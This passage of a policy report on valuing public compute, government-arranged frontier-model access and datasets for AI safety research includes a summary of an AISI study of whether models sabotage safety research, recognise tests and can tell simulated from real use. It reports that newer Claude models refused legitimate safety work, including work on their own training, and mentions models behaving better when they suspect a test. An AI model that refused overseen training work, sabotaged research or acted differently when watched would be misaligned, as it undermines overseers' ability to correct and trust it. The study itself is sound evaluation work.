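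Governments use the OECD's Frascati Manual to measure spending on research and development. Under its rules, statisticians record the whole cost of a machine as capital spending when the owner pays for it, and leave out depreciation in later years. Isambard-AI would therefore appear mostly in the statistics for the years of its construction. When an institution uses a public building without paying rent, the manual allows statisticians to add a notional charge, such as an estimated market value, so that research in free buildings doesn't look cheaper than research in rented ones. But they must not count the same cost twice, as they would if they recorded the price of a supercomputer and then added a rental charge for its users.

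The UK's Subsidy Control Act 2022 limits how public bodies can help businesses. When the help isn't money, officials work out its gross cash equivalent, the amount of cash that would give the company the same advantage. For free computer time, this is broadly the market price minus anything the company pays. Officials generally have to enter subsidies of more than £100,000 in a public database, which may therefore contain official valuations of AIRR's larger awards to companies.

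| Rules | What they are for | Price they favour |
|---|---|---|
| US grant rules | Limiting what a recipient can claim as its own contribution | Market rental price, as a maximum |
| US accounting standards | Showing non-profits' gifts in kind in their accounts | Market price |
| Frascati Manual | Measuring national research spending | What the owner paid, when it paid; sometimes an estimated market charge |
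| UK subsidy rules | Limiting government help to businesses | Market price, less any payment |

The main conflict is between market price and cost. A non-profit that used 50,000 GPU-hours in 2027 might record about £94,000 in that year's accounts. The construction cost of those hours would already be in the research statistics for earlier years, and most of the remaining cost would be in the host's running costs. Adding the £94,000 to the government's research spending would count the same support twice.

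A company that receives free time under the British rules benefits from a low valuation. UKRI's guidance for AIRR's Rapid Access route gives no price per GPU-hour, although officials need one to apply the limit of 70 per cent on compute's share of a small company's industrial research costs. For the maximum award of 20,000 GPU-hours, the price makes a large difference to what the company must spend:

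| Price per GPU-hour | Value of award | Smallest project allowed | Company's own spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1.54, full cost | £30,800 | £44,000 | £13,200 |
| £3.13, the government's own figure in June 2026 | £62,500 | £89,300 | £26,800 |
| £5.25, Amazon's list price after the cut | £105,000 | £150,000 | £45,000 |

At Amazon's price, the award would also exceed the £100,000 threshold for the subsidy database. A small start-up working on AI safety might be able to spend £13,200 of its own money but not £45,000, so the valuation could determine whether it can accept the award.

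### How the government values AIRR time

The clearest official price comes from an announcement about a programming contest. In June 2026 the UK government promised 160,000 GPU-hours on AIRR to developers of open-source AI tools for public services. *New backing for open-source AI builders* (2026) valued the time at "over £500,000", or at least £3.13 per GPU-hour, but doesn't explain how officials reached that value.

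The £3.13 value for an hour is about twice the estimated full cost of £1.54. It equals about $4.17, which is less than Amazon's list price after the 2025 cut but more than smaller cloud companies charged that year. Officials may have used a commercial price, or a full cost that assumed a shorter life for the computer and included more overheads. In either case, a tally that valued computer time at £3.13 an hour and grants at the amount actually paid would count £1 spent on AIRR as about £2 of support.

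The government has also valued the access that start-ups receive, at around £20 million a year according to Digital Watch's *UK opens supercomputing access to boost AI startups*. That must be the total for all the companies, because at £3.13 an hour even the maximum award of a million GPU-hours is worth about £3.1 million. At that price, £20 million would buy 6.4 million GPU-hours, or 13 million at the estimated full cost.

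The first awards offer some support for the higher price. According to the University of Bristol, six start-ups were to receive computer time in the first round, and a seventh received investment. If each of the six used the maximum of a million hours in a year, their time would be worth about £18.8 million at £3.13 an hour, which is close to £20 million, and £9.2 million at full cost. However, the companies may have received less than the maximum, and others have joined since.

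At the government's price of £3.13 an hour, the 67 million GPU-hours that start-ups requested from Sovereign AI would be worth over £200 million, about ten times the scheme's reported yearly value. Applicants would presumably have asked for much less if they had expected to pay that price.

The cloud pilot offers each company up to £400,000 in credits, but how much computing this buys depends on the hourly price. The full amount would buy about 76,000 GPU-hours at £5.25 an hour, or about 213,000 at £1.88. The government may also have obtained the credits at a discount, in which case they cost the public less than their face value. The UK government says the companies can also get help from specialist software engineers, which the £400,000 doesn't appear to cover.

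We can also use these prices to estimate the cost of the computer time used by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), whose share of AIRR is unpublished. If AISI used 5 per cent of the hours that Isambard-AI supplied, the full cost would be about £2.9 million a year, or about £6 million at the government's price. Both amounts are small compared with AISI's funding of £66 million a year.

Companies may eventually pay for time on Isambard-AI, which would give analysts an actual price. When the machine opened in July 2025, TechInformed reported that its managers were still developing a cost model. The managers wanted to match or undercut public cloud providers without harming the commercial sector. A charge set that way would depend on cloud prices, so it might differ from the machine's full cost.

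### Adjusting for different chips

The price of an hour on one type of chip doesn't apply to another. Delta mainly has Nvidia's older A100 and A40 chips. Suppose these ran the work of Hegde's team at 40 per cent of the speed of an H100. The 50,000 hours would then equal 20,000 hours on an H100, and their value at Isambard-AI's full cost would fall from £77,000 to £30,800.

One solution is to convert all computer time to its equivalent on a standard chip before pricing it. Technopolis used the H100 for this in its forecast of demand for AI computing, according to Salmon. An analyst could do the same for the Intel chips in Dawn, the AMD chips in Zenith and the various machines in NAIRR.

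The right conversion depends on the work, however. DSIT explains that developers usually train models with fairly precise numbers but often run finished models with less precise ones, which is faster and takes less memory. The H100 has special circuits for one less precise format, 8-bit floating point, and the A100 does not. A team that trains models may therefore gain less from the newer H100 than a team that sends millions of test questions to a finished model. Chips with more memory can also run larger models, and adjusting for speed does not account for this.

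Ideally, a team would time a small sample of its own work on both chips. Without such a test, an analyst can use a range of conversion rates and show how much the result varies. If the older chips ran at 30 to 60 per cent of the H100's speed, Hegde's allocation would be worth £23,100 to £46,200 at Isambard-AI's full cost.

An analyst tallying public spending shouldn't need this conversion. The tally depends on how much the government spent on Delta itself, which requires a separate cost calculation. A slow chip can cost more per unit of useful work than a fast one, especially if it uses a lot of electricity.

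### Falling prices and long pledges

Chips also improve while a scheme is running. DSIT says the performance of machine learning chips improves by 31 per cent a year. Isambard-AI ranked as the world's eleventh most powerful supercomputer in November 2025 and the fifteenth a year later, as Salmon notes. It was no slower, but other machines had overtaken it.

Falling computing prices matter most for pledges that last several years. Suppose a company promises the same number of H100-hours every year for five years and values each year's hours at $10 million, for a total of $50 million. If new chips do 31 per cent more work each year for the same price, the market value of a given amount of computing falls by about 24 per cent a year. The hours would be worth $10 million in the first year but $3.4 million in the fifth, and the whole pledge would be worth about $31 million.

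A company could instead promise $10 million worth of computing at each year's prices for five years. It could announce the same $50 million as a company that supplied the first year's amount every year, but the amount of computing would grow each year, and researchers would get about 84 per cent more in total.

Nvidia has promised British safety researchers computing worth $50 million a year for five years. How much computing they get depends on the price per hour. At an assumed market price of $2.50, each year's $50 million would buy 20 million H100-hours, while at Amazon's price after the 2025 cut it would buy about seven million. If Nvidia fixes the number of hours at the start, their value will probably fall over the five years, but if it fixes the dollar amount and updates the price each year, the number of hours will probably rise.

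Rental prices don't always fall steadily, because a chip shortage can push them up even as the chips age. Pricing each year's hours when researchers use them is therefore better than applying a forecast to the whole pledge at the start.

### Waiting times and restrictions

Free computer time often comes with limits that a paying customer would not accept. In AIRR's 2026 open call, successful projects had usage quotas throughout, so a team couldn't always run a large experiment when it wanted to. The UK government would not accept requests to delay the start of an award significantly, and it could pause access for urgent national work. A customer who rents chips from a cloud company can usually start and stop at will.

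Cloud companies sell some of their spare capacity on similar terms. They can take it back at short notice, so they charge much less than the normal price. Amazon advertises discounts of up to 90 per cent. AIRR's users have more security, since the government promises as much notice as possible and help with rescheduling. Still, an analyst estimating what the time is worth to users should probably use something less than the price of guaranteed access.

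Waiting for computer time also costs money. Even UKRI's Rapid Access route can take up to two months from application to access, and a team that has already hired its researchers must pay them while it waits. If their salaries come to £15,000 a month and they can do nothing else useful, a two-month wait costs the team £30,000, almost two-fifths of the £77,000 full cost of 50,000 GPU-hours. Most teams would find other work in the meantime, so the usual loss is smaller.

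DSIT reports that one of UKRI's own groups of AI chips was oversubscribed by 350 per cent in 2024. Each rejected team spent time on an application, and the value of the awards doesn't include that time.

On the other hand, public machines can offer things that are hard to buy. Isambard-AI's fast internal network lets thousands of chips work on one problem, and its users can get help from the centre's staff. Hindley, the official responsible for AIRR, cites an Alzheimer's project that uses sensitive blood-test data from the National Health Service, which patients would not want on a less secure system. A safety group that studies dangerous capabilities might value that security too, and could reasonably pay more than the market price for it.

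None of these adjustments changes what the government spent. If a team values its 50,000 hours at only £50,000 because of quotas and delays, the full cost is still £77,000, and the £27,000 difference is a loss that a cash grant might have avoided.

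## Access to frontier models arranged by governments

A public supercomputer can run any AI model whose developer lets people download it. Companies keep most frontier models on their own servers, so a researcher needs the company's permission to study one, even if that only means opening an account and paying. Governments sometimes arrange access for outside researchers or for their own institutes. Some of this access has a published price, but the kinds that safety researchers find hardest to get are usually not for sale.

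### Levels of access

Most people use a frontier model by sending it a question and reading the answer. Safety researchers can learn a lot this way, such as how often a model gives dangerous advice, but some research requires more access. A model that refuses to explain how to make a dangerous virus may lack the knowledge, or it may have the knowledge but be trained to refuse. The difference matters if an attacker finds a way past the refusals, and testers can measure it properly only on a version with weaker safeguards.

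| Access | What researchers can do | Safety research it permits | On sale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | Send text and read the answers, under the company's usage rules | Tests for bias, errors and unsafe answers | Yes |
| Higher limits | Send many more queries in the same time | Large automated tests; searches for rare failures | Often, to customers who spend more |
| Full reasoning | Read what a model writes while working through a problem | Checking whether it suspects a test or plans to deceive | For some models; others show only a summary or nothing |
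| Reduced safeguards | Query a version that refuses less | Measuring what an attacker could get from the model | Rarely |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on their own examples | Testing how easily extra training removes safeguards | For some models |
| Internal readings | Record the activity of the model's artificial neurons | Working out how it reaches answers; detecting deception | Rarely, for models that companies keep private |
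| Weights | Copy the numbers the model learned and run it themselves | All of the above, and experiments that alter the model | No for private models; free for open ones |

Higher limits matter because some failures are rare. If a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 conversations has about a 1 per cent chance of catching it, while a test of 300,000 has about a 95 per cent chance.

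Testers can get any of these levels of access before a model is released. Testers who find a problem early can persuade the company to fix it before the public uses the model. They can still report a problem after release, but attackers may find it first.

Companies are most reluctant to share weights, because anyone who steals a copy can use the model without restrictions. An announcement that a government has "access to a model" could mean anything from an ordinary account to a copy of the weights, so an analyst should find out which before valuing it.

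### Credits through NAIRR

In the United States, NAIRR arranges model access for researchers outside government, including through credits OpenAI pledged for safety research. The first call required publishable results, so award recipients could publish unflattering findings about a model without first asking a government institute. OpenAI's usage rules still applied to their queries.

API credits normally buy the same access that any paying customer gets. They save a laboratory money but don't provide unreleased models or versions with fewer safeguards. This makes them fairly easy to value and, for a laboratory with cash, easy to replace.

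### The British institute's agreements

The AI Security Institute (AISI) gets deeper access, under agreements that developers enter voluntarily. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, it credits Anthropic and OpenAI with giving it tools and safeguard details that are not public. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a relationship that began with consultations and grew into access at various stages of a model's development. Google DeepMind (2025) promised to share proprietary models, data and ideas with AISI, and to publish joint reports.

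AISI's own staff use these models and publish some of their results. Outside researchers can learn from those results but can't query an unreleased model themselves. AISI could give Geodesic Research time on Isambard-AI because the government paid for the machine, but Geodesic's API credits came from the companies, which decide who may use their models. AISI's Alignment Project can give grantees compute and credits as well as cash, but that doesn't give them the institute's early access to models.

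### The American center's agreements

The American counterpart to AISI is a small unit of the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and by October 2026 was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. These gave it access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a limited period before its release in October 2024. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* summarised the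 findings for the public and linked to a detailed technical report.

In May 2026 the center announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give the center versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards. Evaluators from other parts of government can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities. Classified testing suits research on weapons and cyberattacks, where publishing full results could help an attacker.

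The public now learns much less from this access than it did in 2024. CAISSI has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. Members of Congress began asking why in August. The center has $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, and no permanent director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Some critics told the Associated Press that political pressure could alter or suppress the center's findings. Others thought the move might bring it more influence and money.

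Unpublished tests can still count as safety research, because they check for dangerous behaviour and may lead a company to fix it. But outside researchers cannot check the methods or build on them. A tally should separate these tests from published studies, since 40 secret evaluations support the research field very differently from 40 public ones.

A second American arrangement gives selected organisations early access. Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed in June 2026, asks developers to voluntarily let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before "trusted partners" receive them. Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) explains that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard for which models qualify and decides whether a model meets it.

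Early access for trusted partners is aimed at companies that run critical infrastructure, such as power and communications networks, but the government has published no criteria for choosing them. A university safety laboratory therefore cannot tell whether it could qualify. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reported that companies had the same problem in September. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had finalised its testing framework in August but kept it private. Liu proposes that NIST publish criteria based on what an organisation does, and that independent federally funded research centers check the classified tests.

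### The European Union's legal route

The European Union relies more on law. Under the AI Act of 2024, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through an API or other means, including source code, and can fine a company that refuses. American and British institutes have no comparable power under their voluntary agreements. However, the appointed experts work on the Commission's behalf, so academics cannot use this access to pursue their own questions.

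The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to giving outside researchers a route to frontier models. Companies can sign it to show how they will comply with the EU AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, the models' reasoning text, and the versions with the fewest safeguards. They don't have to do this for a model they can show is at least as safe as one that has already passed an assessment.

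Each company publishes its own selection criteria and chooses the evaluators. It also promises not to retaliate against evaluators who publish their findings, as long as they follow rules such as its policy on disclosing security flaws. Researchers have to apply to the company, and no EU body guarantees them a place. The Digital Services Act, another EU law, gives approved researchers access to data from very large online platforms and search engines, which is different from access to an AI model's safeguards or reasoning.

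| Arrangement | Who uses the model | Terms | Who publishes | Reaches independent researchers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR credits | Researchers with awards | Usually the access that paying customers get | The researchers | Yes |
| AISI agreements | AISI staff | Voluntary; includes unreleased models and private details | AISI, sometimes with the company | Mostly through published results |
| CAISSI agreements | CAISSI and other government evaluators | Voluntary; includes models without safeguards and classified tests | CAISSI, which has stopped publishing | No |
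| US trusted partners | Organisations chosen in a government-led process | Early access; no public criteria | No public rule | Unclear |
| EU AI Act | The Commission and experts it appoints | Legal power to evaluate models | The Commission | Only by appointment |
| EU Code of Practice | Evaluators chosen by each company | Free access, with exceptions | The evaluators | Yes, if the company selects them |

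### A test of sabotage before release

One AISI study shows what government-arranged access can add. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 and three of Anthropic's Claude models: Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release snapshot of Opus 4.5. The researchers could read the Claude models' full reasoning but not GPT-5's.

The team wanted to know whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would deliberately do bad work on safety projects. Such a model could weaken the research meant to keep later models under control, and its developers might mistake the sabotage for ordinary errors.

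The researchers started with Petri, an open-source testing tool. In Petri, one AI model plays the human user and simulates the computer that the tested model is trying to operate. The team used Sonnet 4.5 for this role, and it could return to an earlier point in a conversation and try a different approach, for example when the tested model refused to continue. Petri's invented tools and replies often looked unrealistic, so the team built a version that imitates Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, as Anthropic's staff might use it internally.

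Each scenario combined four features: the aim of the research, the task, whether the research would change the tested model, and whether the model worked alone or with a user. For instance, a model might have to write training data to make itself less inclined towards self-preservation. It could sabotage that project by writing ineffective data.

The team found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. An automated grader flagged a small share of conversations, but people checked a sample of these and judged every one a false alarm. In most cases the model had given a reasonable justification for an imperfect choice.

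The two newest Claude models often refused to help at all. They objected to some research aims, such as reducing a model's tendency to report suspected wrongdoing, and sometimes said that an AI system shouldn't take part in its own training. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 refused much less often. Refusals depended mainly on the aim of the research, and whether the research would change the tested model made no overall difference.

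A model that recognises a test might behave better than it normally would, so the researchers also counted how often each model mentioned that it might be in one. The Opus 4.5 snapshot did so in 12.7 per cent of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1 per cent with it, compared with 26.5 and 36.3 per cent for Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the team could not see its reasoning, so this is weak evidence that it did not recognise one. The difference in access made the results for the two companies' models hard to compare.

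The team then asked models to tell its simulated conversations from records of real work that AISI staff had done with Claude Code. When both contained ordinary tasks, the best model was right only 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The sabotage scenarios were easier to spot, partly because they involved unusually sensitive work. Souly and colleagues also warn that their tests could miss a model that sabotages research only when it is very confident that nobody will catch it.

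Some of this work could have been done outside a government institute, because Petri is public and anyone with an account could query the released Claude models. The special access consisted mainly of the pre-release snapshot and the full reasoning text. The snapshot was unavailable for one comparison, so the AISI team used the released version of Opus 4.5, which had given very similar results on related measures.

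The study also shows how safeguards can obstruct safety research. A researcher tried to edit transcripts so that models would say they were in real use even during a test. Sonnet 4.5 refused to help until the researcher explained in writing why the work mattered, and the Opus 4.5 snapshot refused even with the explanation. A version with fewer safeguards might have saved the team time, which is one reason such versions are valuable even to researchers who don't study weapons or cyberattacks.

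### Pricing API credits

Companies charge for API use by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Output tokens, which the model writes, cost more than input tokens, which it reads. The value of a project's use is:

**value = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price**

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it charged $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. Suppose a university team uses that model at those prices to run 2,000 simulated conversations. Each conversation has 20 turns, and each turn adds 2,000 tokens, 500 of them written by the model.

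The team pays for more input than this suggests, because the model rereads the whole conversation at every turn. It reads 2,000 tokens on the first turn, 4,000 on the second and 40,000 on the twentieth, for a total of 420,000 over the 20 turns. It writes 500 tokens per turn, or 10,000 in total. One conversation costs $2.10 for input and $0.25 for output, or $2.35, and all 2,000 conversations cost $4,700.

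The team could pay much less by using caching, in which the company stores text that the model has already read. Anthropic charged $6.25 per million tokens to store text for a short time and $0.50 per million to read it again. Each conversation would then cost about $0.25 for 40,000 new tokens, $0.19 for 380,000 repeated ones and $0.25 for output. The project's total would fall to $1,380, although the model would read and write the same text.

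Suppose the team received $10,000 in credits, and that serving the model costs the company 30 per cent of what it charges. The 30 per cent is only illustrative, because companies rarely publish that figure.

| What the analyst counts | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|
| Credits offered | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Credits redeemed, at list price | $4,700 | $1,380 |
| Company's extra cost, at 30% of the price | $1,410 | $414 |

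Credits redeemed are the best measure of what the team received, because a small customer would have had to pay about that much. Counting all the credits offered would more than double the figure, even without caching. Unused credits often expire, and the laboratory can't spend them on anything else, as it could with unused cash.

The company's extra cost of providing access is lower than the list price because the price also helps pay for staff, profit and training the model. The extra cost, like the marginal cost of computer time, depends on spare capacity, and outsiders can seldom calculate it. A tally can use the list price to value the researcher's benefit, provided it doesn't present the same figure as the company's cost.

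A low API bill, such as the one for *LPS-Bench*, is a poor measure of how important the access is, because a team cannot run a private model on a public supercomputer, however much time it has.

### Access that nobody sells

Pre-release models and versions without safeguards have no list price. An analyst could estimate their value from staff time or substitutes, or describe the access without pricing it.

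The company spends staff time arranging the access. If two engineers who each cost $300,000 a year work on it for six weeks, the cost is about $69,000. A company could report this spending, but it is a poor measure of value to researchers, because a company with a slow, complicated approval process would appear more generous than one that provided the same model in an afternoon. It also leaves out the risk that someone will steal or misuse the model, which may be the company's main reason for refusing access.

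Valuing access at the price of a substitute works better for some projects than for others. For one comparison in the sabotage study, the released version of Opus 4.5 was a good substitute for the snapshot, so access to the snapshot was worth roughly the API bill. But the released model is no substitute for finding problems before release, and another company's model is no substitute for studying how a particular model behaves. In the same study, GPT-5 and the Opus 4.5 snapshot refused at very different rates.

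Describing the access is usually the most honest choice. A useful entry for the sabotage study would record that AISI staff had a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 and its full reasoning text, and that they published the results in 2026. It would also record that the snapshot still refused many requests and was not always available. The number of days of access and the number of queries would help too. Readers could then compare this arrangement with others without an invented price.

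An analyst who needs a figure could price the queries at the rate the company charged after release and call the result a minimum. If AISI had run the 2,000 conversations in the earlier example on the snapshot, the minimum without caching would be $4,700. That would cover the computing but not the value of early access. The AISI researchers' salaries are already in the institute's budget, so adding them would count them twice.

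### When the company pays

Companies also give researchers access without government involvement. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program has offered up to $1,000 in API credits per project, and Anthropic has run a programme giving credits to safety researchers. Companies can also grant deeper access without going through a government. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit, as an outside evaluator alongside the British and American institutes.

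Companies' own programmes are a useful comparison because they show what researchers might have received anyway. If a team could have obtained $1,000 in credits from a company's own programme and receives $10,000 through NAIRR, NAIRR may have brought it an extra $9,000. But the company paid for all the credits, so it would be wrong to record that $9,000 as government spending, even if the team would not have received it without NAIRR.

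Governments may make a bigger difference to sensitive tests. Anthropic points to their expertise in national security areas such as cybersecurity and intelligence. A university usually has no classified facility for testing whether a model can help build a weapon, and a company may trust a government institute more than an unfamiliar laboratory. But METR's work suggests that an outside group can earn a company's trust on its own, so an analyst shouldn't assume that only governments can arrange deep access.

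In return for access from companies, AI Security Institute researchers look for weaknesses in the companies' models and help strengthen the safeguards. If two researchers, each costing £100,000 a year, spend three months on this for one company, the public has provided £50,000 worth of expert labour. Because both sides contribute, it would be misleading to call the whole arrangement either a corporate gift or public support.

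The simplest way to record access arranged by a government is to count the cost of negotiating and running the arrangement as public spending, and the value of the access as a company contribution. Whether the government deserves further credit depends on whether the company would have granted the access anyway, which is a separate question from who paid.

### When access disappears

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two frontier models it had just released. Anthropic disabled both models worldwide, according to *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026). British companies lost access as a result, and so did American customers.

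The British government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance" of one (Stan, 2026, *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*). About two weeks after the order, the administration let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of cybersecurity and infrastructure organisations. The same day, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). The Commerce Department then lifted its controls on both Anthropic models, and access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

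*The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported in mid-July that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. API credits are of little use to researchers, even American ones, who are not approved to use the model they want to study.

In September the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported that the stated aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. Anthropic had already withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from AISI. This was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model, according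 to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

The request came from the office of Cairncross, who was by then reportedly helping to manage CAISSI. Cairncross thus had a role both in America's own testing and in deciding when Britain could begin testing. In 2024 the two countries' institutes had tested a model together before its release.

By 11 October the administration had reversed its decision, and AISI could again test unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cites a report in The Telegraph, which credited the reversal to lobbying by Narayan, the British AI minister. Because the arrangement is voluntary, access could be interrupted again.

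The UK government has guaranteed AISI dedicated time on AIRR, but it can't guarantee access to American models. During the September interruption, AISI could still run openly available models on Isambard-AI, because a company can't switch off a copy of a model once researchers have downloaded its weights. A government that wants dependable safety research therefore has a reason to pay for public computing even when companies offer free access.

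An interruption to model access, like a wait for computer time, can cost more than the stated value of the access. Suppose a British university team of four, costing £80,000 each a year, was studying a model that became unavailable for two and a half weeks. If the team could do nothing else useful, it would waste about £15,000 in salaries, more than four times the $4,700 of credits in the earlier example. Most teams could switch to another model or write up earlier results, but a project comparing versions of one model might have to start again if the version it was using never returned.

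A yearly entry for brokered access should give the dates it began and ended and list any models the developer withheld. Recording only that AISI "had access" to frontier models in 2026 would leave out the weeks in September and October when it could not test one of the newest.

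## Datasets and test materials

Governments and their partners give safety researchers test questions, software for running tests, confidential records and text for training models. A team that has downloaded a dataset usually keeps it, whereas a company can cut off access to its model. Hardly any of these materials have a published price, and they are harder to value than computer time because any number of teams can use the same dataset at once.

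### What researchers can get

According to NSF, researchers can use open datasets and open models straight away through NAIRR's website, but they must apply for computer time and some model access. Not having to apply for the open datasets saves researchers work, but it leaves no award record of who used the data.

Some of the material, such as IBM's safety and trust benchmarks, is for testing AI systems. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, which lets researchers compare models.

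The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds research for the US military. Its *GARD* describes a programme that produced many of DARPA's tools. The programme studied how an attacker can fool an AI system with small changes to its input, such as a printed pattern that stops a camera system from recognising an object. Its researchers released Armory, software for running repeatable tests of defences, and a toolbox of methods for attacking and defending models. They also released APRICOT, a set of images for testing defences against printed patterns, and sample defences for students to practise on.

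The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offered test methods and datasets from its medical device laboratories to help developers assess the safety and effectiveness of AI products. The laboratories' catalogue covers much more than AI and includes VICTRE, a set of programs that simulates clinical trials of imaging equipment, and recordings from motion sensors and pressure-sensing insoles. FDA warns in its *Regulatory Science Tools Catalog* that it has not evaluated whether the tools suit any particular use.

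Other NAIRR contributions are general-purpose datasets. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, provided Dolma, a huge collection of text for training language models. Safety researchers can search text like this to find out whether a model memorised a dangerous answer or worked it out. The National Institutes of Health provided biomedical data, some of it under controlled access, which means researchers need approval and must follow rules on its use. A safety team could use patient records to test whether a medical AI system reveals private details or works less well for some groups.

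Britain's AISI publishes many of its own test materials. In May 2024 it released Inspect, free software for building and scoring tests of AI models. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, now has more than 200 ready-made tests, according to the AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. In *Announcing Inspect Evals*, Allaire describes the collection as a resource for safety research, though it also covers coding, mathematics and general knowledge.

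AISI's researchers also helped write *AgentHarm*, a benchmark for AI agents, which can use other software and carry out multi-step tasks. Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues argue in the paper that agents may be more dangerous than chatbots if misused, but that researchers have studied agents' resistance to misuse much less than chatbots'. In June 2026 UK AISI released RealityTest, which checks whether AI systems disclose what they are when asked, in text and speech and in five languages.

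### Why downloads don't multiply the cost

Datasets are what economists call non-rival goods, because a second team can copy the file without taking anything from the first, whereas a GPU-hour used by one team is unavailable to everyone else.

Suppose a government agency spends £400,000 building a test set for AI safety research, and 200 teams download it. Five are safety teams, and most of the others are companies checking their products. Multiplying the cost by the number of teams gives £80 million, 200 times what the agency spent. Using a market price can also overstate the spending. If a company sold a similar test set for £5,000 per team, 200 licences would come to £1 million, two and a half times what the agency spent.

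Controlled-access data are a partial exception, because it is correct to multiply some of their costs by the number of teams. Many teams can use the same records, but staff must check each applicant, and each approved team needs space on a secure computer. If this cost £3,000 per team, serving five teams would cost £15,000 and serving 200 would cost £600,000.

Test sets can also lose value through use. Once the questions and answers are online, a company may accidentally include them in its training data, and its next model can then score well by reproducing memorized answers. Evaluators therefore often keep some questions private. A private test set may stay useful for longer, but fewer researchers can benefit from it.

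### Three valuations of one test set

An analyst could value the agency's test set in three ways:

- Cost of production is what the agency spent to create it, here £400,000.
- Cost of making it usable covers work such as cleaning the data, settling legal rights and providing secure access. Suppose this cost another £50,000, of which £20,000 went on cleaning.
- Benefit to users is what the test set was worth to the teams, for example the work it saved them. Suppose each safety team would otherwise have spent £30,000 on a substitute, and each of the other 195 teams would have spent £2,000.

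The last column of the table gives the safety teams' part. For the two costs, it divides the total equally among all 200 teams.

| What the analyst counts | All 200 teams | Five safety teams |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of production | £400,000 | £10,000 |
| Cost of making it usable | £50,000 | £1,250 |
| Benefit to users | £540,000 | £150,000 |
| Mistake: licence price × teams | £1 million | £25,000 |
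| Mistake: cost of production × teams | £80 million | £2 million |

Dividing the production cost by the number of teams makes the safety teams' share depend on how many others download the test set. If another 200 companies downloaded it, the safety teams' share would fall from £10,000 to £5,000, although the agency would have spent the same amount and the safety teams would have the same test set.

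Which costs to include in a tally of public spending depends on why the data exist. If the agency built the test set for researchers, both costs are support for research, £450,000 in total. If it had already built the test set for another purpose, such as checking its own chatbots, only the £50,000 is new support. The same reasoning applies to hospital records, which a health service would keep even if no researcher asked for them.

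Large data projects mostly count as a cost of making data usable. Bruch (2026) reports in *National Data Platform Receives NSF Category I Award* that NSF will spend $24.5 million over five years on a platform that helps researchers find, share and analyse existing data. The award is part of NSF's $83 million for data systems. The platform serves every field of science, so an analyst would need evidence of a specific safety use before counting any of the award as safety support.

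Benefit is the best guide to whether the test set was worth building, but it is the hardest of the three to measure. The £540,000 figure depends on what the teams say they would have done without the test set, and some might have done nothing.

### How national accounts value data

The System of National Accounts is the international standard countries use to calculate figures such as gross domestic product. The latest version, *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025), which the UN Economic and Social Council endorsed in June 2025, treats data as an asset that people produce, like software. The previous version counted the cost of organising a database but left out the cost of acquiring or producing the data in it.

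Most organisations produce data for their own use, so there is no sale price. The United Nations' *Digitalisation*, a draft chapter of the new standard, values such data at the cost of production. Guidance from the working group that oversees the standard, ISWGNA's *Handbook on measuring data in the System of National Accounts*, gives a method for estimating it:

**value of data = staff × average pay × share of time spent producing data × mark-up**

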